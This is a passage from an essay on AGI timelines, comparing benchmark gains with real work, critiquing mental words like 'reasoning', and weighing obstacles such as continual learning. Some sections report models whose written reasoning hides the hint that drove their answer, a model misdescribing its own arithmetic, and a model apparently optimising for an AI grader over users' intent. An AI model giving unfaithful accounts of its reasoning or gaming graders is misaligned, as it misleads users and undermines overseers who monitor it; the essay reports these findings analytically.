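A bigger problem is that the two sets of human times mean different things. METR's times are for people new to the work, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. In 2025, METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix problems in its software. If OpenAI's two-hour tasks would take its own researchers two hours, METR might have recorded them as taking ten or twenty hours. Nobody has timed people on the OpenAI tasks, though, so it isn't clear whose speed the AI system's estimates reflect.

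The table shows how much of the gap would remain after the full tenfold allowance, and how long AI would take to close it at one doubling every four months.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task at 80% success | 9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Estimate from benchmarks is longer by | 41 times | 33 times |
| Time to close that gap | 21 months | 20 months |
| Gap after a tenfold allowance | 4.1 times | 3.3 times |
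| Time to close the remaining gap | 8 months | 7 months |

If real work improved as quickly as benchmarks, Naam's gap would therefore delay a short timeline by less than two years. His claim that the gap is growing matters more. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check, using the same kind of curve that METR fits. Treat the shorter tasks as taking 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 (the geometric means of each range), and draw the curve through the two success rates for each month:

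| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents improved on real work nearly as fast as they do on METR's tasks, but at 80% they hardly improved. So Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be reading their data correctly. Agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The best answer to Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar was that the 50% and 80% growth rates are very similar on METR's tasks. His complaint looks stronger on real work, where the two rates differ.

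The calculation is crude because it uses two points for each month and extends the curve to much shorter tasks. Slow growth at 80% could also be due to the requests rather than the models. If 15% of the requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can succeed more than 85% of the time, and reaching 80% overall would take 94% success on the rest. Better models would then barely move the 80% line until people wrote better requests.

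### Tasks that need judgement

In a November report by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added messier tasks to its measurements. Models had to design evaluations, which none did usefully, and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that they scored the arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and said the result didn't surprise him.

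Part of the reason may be that trial-and-error training needs quick, clear feedback, but it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Marcus likewise expects the recent gains to be largest where formal checking is possible.

Users have noticed something similar in OpenAI's newest model. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. These are users' impressions from the first days after release, and Zvi had thought this kind of problem was over. If he is right that it has come back, a model's test results can improve even as it becomes harder to work with.

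### AI as a normal technology

Some people think that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. Researchers have to improve the methods, then companies have to build products with them, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took about forty years. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

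Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmark scores are a good measure of usefulness. A model can demonstrate legal knowledge by passing the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Their account fits Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results well. It may also answer Hanania, who accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right and asks why it has led to so little growth or job loss. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would be an AGI even if every company took twenty years to start using it, so the absence of an economic boom is only weak evidence about what AI can do.

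OpenAI is a good place to test whether the gap between tests and work comes from slow adoption or lack of ability, because hardly anything there holds adoption back. The staff are experts with ready access to agents, and the company wants to automate its own research. According to Infobae, the average researcher in October ran 11 times as much agent work as in May, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days every day. Yet the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, so a good part of the gap must come from a lack of ability, or at least of reliability.

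The same figures are a problem for the "normal technology" view. Electric motors needed new factories, but an agent that could do a whole remote job would need little more than an account and a manager. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades is plausible as long as AI remains a tool that people have to build their work around. It becomes much less plausible if AI reaches the standard it failed to meet in Epoch's test.

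### The comparison with 1970

A few AI programs of around 1970 did real work. DENDRAL, at Stanford, helped chemists work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. But its builders had to enter the chemical knowledge by hand, and the program was no use for anything else. A forecaster in 1970 would have found almost no way to measure how well AI did ordinary tasks, because no program could even attempt most of them.

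At OpenAI, the same kind of agent monitors training runs, answers questions and writes code, without anyone having simplified those jobs first. It often fails, but its success rate on work that people needed done has doubled in seven months. Symbolic AI had no comparable record outside the laboratory, so the blocks world is a poor analogy for the progress of language models.

The remaining gap is wide enough to change a forecast. On the rough curves above, agents at OpenAI would reach tasks that take a working month in about 2029 at 50% success, but not until about 2041 at 80% success, which is too late to count as a short timeline. Both dates depend on seven months of figures that an AI system estimated for a single company, and a small change in the October figures would move the later date by years.

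## Words that credit a program with more than it does

Programmers in the 1960s named some parts of their programs after abilities the programs didn't have. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked the habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). If a programmer writes a routine for working out what English sentences mean and calls it UNDERSTAND, the name doesn't change how the computer runs it. But seeing the word every day can lead the programmer to believe that the routine understands English before anyone has checked. McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for such names. He suggested renaming the routine G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince himself or anyone else that it did some part of understanding.

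One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a program that Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote in the late 1950s. It solved puzzles and logic exercises. McDermott thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. People who think they have a general problem solver may expect that they mainly need to make it faster, when they still have to find out how to solve most problems. The name may have misled Simon when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But he had also watched his programs prove theorems, and we can't now tell how much each influenced him.

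The essay ridicules two other mistakes, one of which is also relevant to forecasting. Ireson-Paine's summary in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* describes a researcher who identifies the faults in the first version of a program and then acts as if they had already written the second. People who list the faults of today's language models and assume the next model will fix them reason similarly. They have more justification, since the next model has usually appeared within months and fixed some of the faults.

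McDermott admitted at the end that most people in AI were responsible and did good work, and he counted himself among the offenders.

### Builders and users

People often confuse wishful mnemonics with the ELIZA effect. ELIZA was a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. Many users began to credit the program with understanding, and explaining how it worked didn't always change their minds. Weizenbaum was alarmed that such short conversations could have this effect on ordinary people.

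ELIZA's output misled its users but not Weizenbaum, who had written the rules and knew what they did. A wishful mnemonic misleads the builder, and can do so even if the program never has a user. The builder's mistake seems more dangerous for forecasts, because forecasters are often the builders or their colleagues.

The two mistakes are harder to separate with language models. Nobody wrote the rules inside the network, so its developers mostly have to judge it by its output, as ELIZA's users did. That output also contains flattering labels. Reasoning models tend to print "hmm", "wait" and "aha" on the way to an answer, much as people do in the text the models learned from. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek singled out one such "aha moment" as an impressive result when they published their reasoning model R1.

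### Renaming "reasoning"

If we called a reasoning model's writing of intermediate text "R" instead of "reasoning", it would still be impressive, because models generally solve more hard problems with it than without it. But the name "R" would give us no reason to assume that the text records how the model got its answer, or that a longer text means the model worked harder.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people shouldn't assume either. Their most striking evidence comes from networks they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, took to explore it, and the path A\* found. A\* follows exact rules, so software could check whether the steps a network produced were valid. The validity of the steps was only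 loosely related to whether the network's path was correct.

The team then trained more networks on examples that paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. These networks did as well as the first ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and mismatched steps. The length of the text was also a poor measure of a maze's difficulty. A network trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long texts for a grid with no walls, which A\* can solve with hardly any searching.

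These experiments show that intermediate text can help a network even if the text makes no sense as an explanation. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which learn from human writing, where the steps usually support the conclusion. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some of the text may be interpretable, but say that this may be an accident and that sensible-looking text is no reason to trust the answer that follows it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but allows that the text may have a function inside the model that researchers can discover.

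The same group also showed people a model's answer, either alone or with its intermediate text (or a summary of it). Participants had no way to check the answer themselves. Those who saw the added text trusted the answer more, whether or not it was right. This is the ELIZA effect again, and it could affect anyone whose forecast depends on impressions from using these models every day.

"Thinking" means much the same as R when AI companies use it, so it has the same problems. "Understanding" is worse, because people don't agree on how to test for it, and naming a test after it doesn't help. Mitchell gives the example of the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. When machines overtook people on this and similar benchmarks, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But many of these benchmarks let a program score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the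 questions. Mitchell doesn't object to comparing machines with people. She called analogy central to intelligence in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021). The mistake is to say that a program "reads" without checking how far the analogy holds.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

The most famous criticism of the word "thinking" is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including a version of the blocks world, and gradually made each one harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

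On easy puzzles, models without intermediate text did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also wrote less intermediate text, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

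In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that much of the failure came from the experiments' design. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen also pointed out that long solutions can exceed a model's output limit, and that some models stop early, with text stating that the answer is being kept short. When he asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always produced a correct one.

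The point about River Crossing is correct, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. The other points are less convincing. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000 tokens the models had, but most models failed before reaching nine disks. The program he asked for is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times, and he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

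Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let the model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it did well even with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

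Occasional wrong moves can explain part of the Tower of Hanoi result without any special barrier. If one wrong move ruins the solution, a model that gets each move right 99.73% of the time has an even chance of solving eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.001% |

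A small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. It would also explain why giving the models the method made no difference, if they already had it and were making mistakes in carrying it out. But it can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both.

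These models date from the first half of 2025 and worked without a board to look at or a program to check their moves. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves under those conditions. With software to check each step, Claude has since helped to write a proof tens of thousands of lines long. The puzzle experiments are good evidence that these models carried out long procedures unreliably, but very poor evidence about what AI will be able to do by 2030.

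The sceptics also disagree with each other about the words. Shojaee and colleagues call the amount of intermediate text "reasoning effort" and treat its decline on hard puzzles as a sign of a limit on reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues reject that interpretation.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's text mentions what determined its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models either example questions whose correct option was always (A) or a question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both changes made the models choose wrong options more often. The user's suggestions had the larger effect, cutting one model's accuracy by 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion,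 and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong option.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They asked questions with and without a hint about the answer, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. So a reader would usually have misunderstood why the model chose its answer.

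These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR later repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode, and found that the models nearly always wrote the steps out. The written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it usually does on the long tasks that matter most for forecasts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that stood for Texas, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This finding passes the renaming test, because the evidence is the effect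 of the swap, which is the same whatever anyone calls the process.

The same study contains a case where the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was wrong. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, then combining the two. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how typical either case is.

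"Reasoning" is therefore an accurate word for some of what happens inside a language model, but the text a model writes about its reasoning can be accurate or invented. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor AI systems by reading that text. It matters much less for forecasts, which mostly depend on whether the final answers are right.

### The opposite mistake

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, warned in 2021 that critics of AI hype were also misleading people by understating what AI could do, which he called underclaiming. In one of his examples, researchers kept citing a 2017 experiment as evidence of a weakness in language technology in general after much better systems had replaced the ones tested. The experiment had added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Bowman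 worried that underclaiming would make researchers lose credibility and leave people unprepared for the harm that more capable systems could do.

Bowman later joined Anthropic, which has an interest in people taking AI's abilities seriously, but his argument doesn't depend on where he works. Anyone who cites Apple's puzzle results in late 2026 as evidence of a limit on current models is making the mistake he described.

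Renaming a program's routines can also encourage people to credit it with too little. Almost anything sounds unimpressive if described at a low enough level, and people have often stopped counting an ability as intelligence once a computer had it, as they did with chess. Calling a routine G0034 only removes its name as evidence of what it does. The programmer still has to look at what the routine does, and it might do a lot.

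The renaming test applies to sceptics as well. The argument "Language models don't really understand anything, so AGI must be far away" depends on the word "understand" as much as the hype does. A sceptic who drops the word has to name a task that models will go on failing. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that scepticism might be premature, because they knew of no decisive reason why models like GPT-3 could never come to understand language. They also said it was by no means obvious that such models could, so their conclusion doesn't help either side much in predicting when AGI will arrive.

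### A short-timeline argument without mental words

Rewriting a forecast without wishful mnemonics can show how much it depends on them. The left-hand column below contains a typical argument for a short timeline.

| With mental words | Without them | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Models have learned to reason. | Models that write intermediate text get more checkable problems right. | Scored tests |
| They can think for longer every year. | The length of task they complete half the time doubles every three to seven months. | Scored tasks, mostly in software |
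| Soon they will think as well as researchers. | By 2027 or 2028 they will complete month-long software tasks half the time. | Extrapolation of that trend |
| So they will be able to do AI research themselves. | They will also succeed at long tasks with vague goals, which no program can score. | A few small tests, mostly failures |
| Then they will make themselves smarter. | AI systems will speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating. | Early and disputed measurements |

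The first two steps hardly change, because they were already about scores. The third becomes an extrapolation that people can check in a year or two. The fourth depended on the mental words. If models thought as well as researchers, it would follow that they could do research. Completing month-long software tasks half the time doesn't imply that, so the forecaster needs separate evidence that success carries over to messier work. The last step is a separate claim with either wording.

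A forecast can therefore be restated without mental words, but the forecaster then has to acknowledge a gap that those words had hidden. In Simon's day, very little of a forecast could have been restated this way, because there were hardly any scores to put in the middle column.

Some of today's forecasters have already done most of the rewriting. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder by whether a company would rather lose its human programmers or its AI. The name "Superhuman AI Researcher" sounds more extravagant, but the project defines that milestone by a similar choice. Both definitions would work equally well if the milestones had names like G0034, though people may disagree about when a company would make these choices.

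The AI companies' own labels need more care. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Outsiders could check that claim about tasks if they had the records. But the definition doesn't cover other things a human intern does, such as remembering last week's conversation, noticing when the instructions make no sense, and usually needing less help by the end of the summer.

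Anthropic's figure for the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" has the same problem. Someone who leads a project usually decides what is worth doing and takes the blame if it goes wrong, but Claude can count as leading work that a person chose and supervised. The figure is also based partly on Claude's own ratings rather than scored outcomes.

Of the two labels, "intern" is more likely to distort a forecast. Good interns often become researchers within a few years, so the name suggests that the system will soon become an automated researcher. A forecaster who called the system G0034 would have to ask how quickly its success rate is rising on longer and vaguer tasks.

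## Obstacles nobody foresaw, and candidates for language models

A forecast that allows for every known problem can still fail because of an unknown one. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named and described the frame problem, which for many years held up attempts to give machines common sense. Simon couldn't have allowed for it in 1960, because nobody had described it yet. If language models have a similar problem that nobody has described yet, today's short timelines could fail for the same reason.

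### The frame problem

Suppose a red block is in a house, and a programmer gives a logical program two rules. Painting an object a colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. The program then paints the block blue and moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the block in the garden is blue, but the program can prove only that the block is in the garden, because neither rule says that moving a block doesn't change its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses this example to show why the programmer needs two more rules, one saying that moving an object doesn't change its colour and one saying that painting it doesn't change its position.

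Two extra rules are easy to add, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of extra rules is almost the number of actions times the number of properties. If each action changes just one property, ten actions and ten properties need 90 extra rules, and a thousand of each need 999,000. *the history of the frame problem* (sciolizer, 2017) quotes McCarthy and Hayes on having to state that people who own a telephone still own it after looking up a number. In *The Frame Problem Today* (JMC, 1987), McCarthy wrote that people could write out the rules for a few actions, but that this seemed infeasible for a large common-sense database.

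The obvious remedy is a single rule that everything stays the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express this rule, because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. Researchers had to invent new kinds of logic, and it took them until the late 1990s to more or less solve the technical problem. Language models avoid the problem because nobody gives them rules about the effects of actions such as painting.

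The frame problem was hard to foresee for three reasons. It came from the method itself, because only a program that reasons by explicit rules needs a rule for everything that stays the same. It was invisible in small cases like the painted block. And it grew as researchers added knowledge to the program.

Nobody can list the obstacles that remain unforeseen today. But language models have several known weaknesses that share some features with the obstacles missed in the 1960s, and a forecaster can check whether those weaknesses are going away.

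### Learning on the job

A developer normally stops adjusting a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use whatever is in its current input, but it doesn't learn from one session to the next as an employee would.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that this matters. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model and rewrote its bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Users can write longer instructions, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

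Developers can't easily fix this by training the model on its daily work. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a network's knowledge is spread across all its parameters, so adjusting them for something new can overwrite older knowledge. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks over 35 years ago.

This is probably the candidate most like the frame problem. It comes from how developers train networks, barely shows up in a short test, and matters more the longer a job lasts. A model and a new employee might do equally well on their first morning, but after six months the employee would be far ahead.

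One possible workaround is to give the model an input so long that it never needs to learn anything permanently. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about two million words in six months of eight-hour days, only a few times more than some models already accept. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* takes this argument seriously, but notes that video uses up the space much faster than text and that models tend to get worse as the input gets longer. Summarising old material saves space but loses details. Dwarkesh Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

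Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that models differ from people only in degree. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and a developer could train a model in the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. He also pointed out that poor learning wasn't what held models back in software, where they were more often confused.

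Anthropic's researchers were optimistic too. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That hasn't happened yet. In September, three researchers from other companies discussed the problem in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which trains models for businesses, said models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

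There are partial solutions. O'Neill described how the company Cursor tests a new version of its coding model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", though he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

Forecasts that take the lack of continual learning into account are still fairly short. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. So continual learning is a good reason to doubt a date of 2027, but even Patel, who did most to draw attention to the problem, didn't think it would take decades to solve.

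### Errors that accumulate

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9%, the chance is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models could never be made reliable, because every token they write is another chance to make a mistake.

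This also looks like the frame problem, since it doesn't show in short tasks and gets worse as they get longer. But the formula assumes that nobody ever fixes a mistake. If the model notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of finishing is

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs 90% of its mistakes completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes but repairs none does equally well. If the first model repairs 99% of its mistakes, it completes the task 99% of the time. People complete long projects in much the same way. Programmers often make mistakes, but they find them by running the program and then fix them.

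Correction matters even more in a long mathematical proof. If a model writes 10,000 lines, gets each one right 99.9% of the time and never corrects anything, its chance of a valid proof is about 1 in 22,000. But if the model writes its proof in Lean, which rejects invalid steps, it can retry the steps that fail.

Correction works only if something reveals the mistake. Software does this in mathematics and much of programming, but a wrong guess about what a client wants can pass every automatic test. Models sometimes catch their own mistakes without such help. Patel noticed in 2025 that the reasoning text of o3 and Gemini 2.5 showed them abandoning unproductive approaches, although such text isn't always a reliable record of their reasoning. But the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time hardly rose between March and October 2026, according to the rough calculation from OpenAI's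 records. This could be because agents still miss many of their mistakes on ordinary work, though vague requests could also explain it.

METR's growing time horizons therefore count strongly against the simple version of LeCun's argument. The remaining difficulty is noticing mistakes in work that no program can check.

### The need for enormous amounts of data

Language models need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a word is roughly one token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen about 50,000 times as many words as an adult, and one trained on 100 trillion has seen about 500,000 times as many.

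People also see and hear a great deal besides words, which might explain part of the difference. But Patel points out that blind and deaf people, who get much less of this input, are just as intelligent. He also doubts the explanation that evolution did most of the training in advance, because the human genome is far too small to store a trained network's parameters. The genome could still store a very good way of learning, but how developers could find one would remain an open question.

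Making models bigger helps them learn from less data, but only up to a point. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the extra loss from limited size and the extra loss from limited data are separate terms. For the best use of a fixed amount of compute, the size term should be about 82% as large as the data term (their exponents were roughly 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, and 0.28/0.34 = 0.82). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total loss. The data term shrinks in proportion to *D*⁻⁰·²⁸, so the model could manage with

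1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data

Extending a formula fitted to real models to infinity is risky, but 8.5 is so much smaller than 50,000 that it is fairly safe to conclude that bigger models trained in the same way won't learn as efficiently as people.

It is less clear that they need to. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can be worthwhile. The company can also buy examples of common work. Patel found advertisements for experts to turn old documents into polished Word files and to write realistic securities filings, so that models could learn from the results. This approach is weakest for rare tasks and for jobs that keep changing, where there may never be many examples.

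Developers could also run out of text to train on. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on synthetic data, which models produce. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, this works well in mathematics and programming, where a model can write many problems and solutions and the developer keeps only those that pass a check.

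*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study, funded by Patel, of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in models than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. So it isn't clear that models have become more efficient learners, but developers have become much better at preparing their training data. The shortage of data now seems most serious for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically.

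### Work that nobody can score or replay

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at a task and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem and reinforce whatever the successful copies did. Patel calls work that allows such repeated attempts "grindable" and thinks this quality matters as much as whether someone can check the result.

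His example is using a computer to shop, book events or file taxes. Checking whether an order went through is easy, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. He thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at mathematics. His explanation fits the results on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, quite well. Scores nearly tripled within about a year, but the test runs on simulated computers that developers can reset as often as they like.

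Developers can build copies of common websites, and AI may soon build them cheaply, but developers can't do the same for winning an election or a court case. If a company takes two years to succeed or fail, owning more chips won't give the developer a clear result any sooner, and nobody can run those two years again with one decision changed.

This weakness also comes from the method and gets worse with scale, because longer projects take longer to judge. Benchmarks mostly leave out such projects, so the weakness tends not to show up in their results.

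AI companies hope that models trained on enough checkable tasks will become good at everything else. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), Patel says he is puzzled that anyone with a short timeline is excited about this training, because nobody would need to teach AI to use Excel in advance if it were about to learn like a person. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a company might train models for specific tasks that customers will pay for now, even if it expects a better method in two years.

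According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei in early 2026 put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and named work that can't be verified as one of his remaining concerns. He thinks models already carry over much of what they learn from checkable tasks. Zvi mostly agrees, but adds that they do less well outside the kinds of task they trained on.

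OpenAI's records give Amodei some support, because its agents do well at communication, which has no automatic check. METR's attempt to have models design evaluations supports the sceptics. Outsiders can't extrapolate from either, partly because nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for predicting text (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

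### Unfamiliar situations

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person who can drive in one city can usually drive in another, but a model can solve a hard problem and then fail at one that looks easier to us. If developers fix each failure by training the model more on that kind of task, its general ability may be improving more slowly than its test scores.

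Patel made the same kind of mistake about the International Mathematical Olympiad as the early researchers who expected too much from chess. Around 2023 he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won a gold medal there would be an AGI. Sanderson thought the medal would turn out to be one more benchmark. Models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and when the two spoke again in *Grant Sanderson* (Patel), Patel said Sanderson had been right.

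A related weakness may be that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically become skill at long ones. Patel sees a hint of this in his 2026 interview with Amodei, who said developers may train models on shorter inputs than customers use, which would explain why the models get worse with long inputs. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the models. Their rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain if they can do only what they have practised, though developers may have trained them on similar games. Patel has suggested two tougher tests: how quickly a model masters a completely new video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

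Generalisation is less like the frame problem than the other candidates are. The frame problem got worse as a program learned more facts, but wider training leaves fewer situations unfamiliar to a model. Generalisation may also be several problems with one name. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects AI to make experiments much easier within a few years. But he writes in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) that this won't make models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, models could keep improving rapidly at familiar kinds of work while remaining poor at unfamiliar ones.

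### Steam engines and announced limits

None of these weaknesses clearly rules out a short timeline, but there could be others, and Rodney Brooks thinks we should expect them. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), he compares neural networks and reinforcement learning to steam power. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines in 1712, and later drove factories, trains, ships and electrical generators. By about 1900, steam was no longer the best answer to new problems. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam was no use for aeroplanes or rockets. Brooks argues that every successful technology eventually reaches such a point. He adds that new ones take decades to become practical, so people should already be working on successors to today's methods.

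Brooks is probably right that neural networks won't always be the best answer to every problem. But short timelines only require them to last until AGI, and he says nobody knows when they will reach their limits or how far they can go. Steam dominated for nearly two centuries, so it is a poor precedent for expecting neural networks to be replaced soon. It lasted because people kept improving it. The separate condenser arrived 57 years after the first pumps, and the turbine more than a century after that, and Brooks counts all of these as steam. A fix for catastrophic forgetting might likewise count as an improvement to neural networks rather than a replacement for them.

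People with short timelines can point to many limits that models have passed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) lists complaints from 2023 that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers and from 2024 that they could barely do school mathematics competitions. In 2025 models won olympiad gold, and in 2026 they solved problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. As recently as early 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He hasn't concluded that continual learning is solved, and he still says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, but he expects automated AI researchers to find what is missing.

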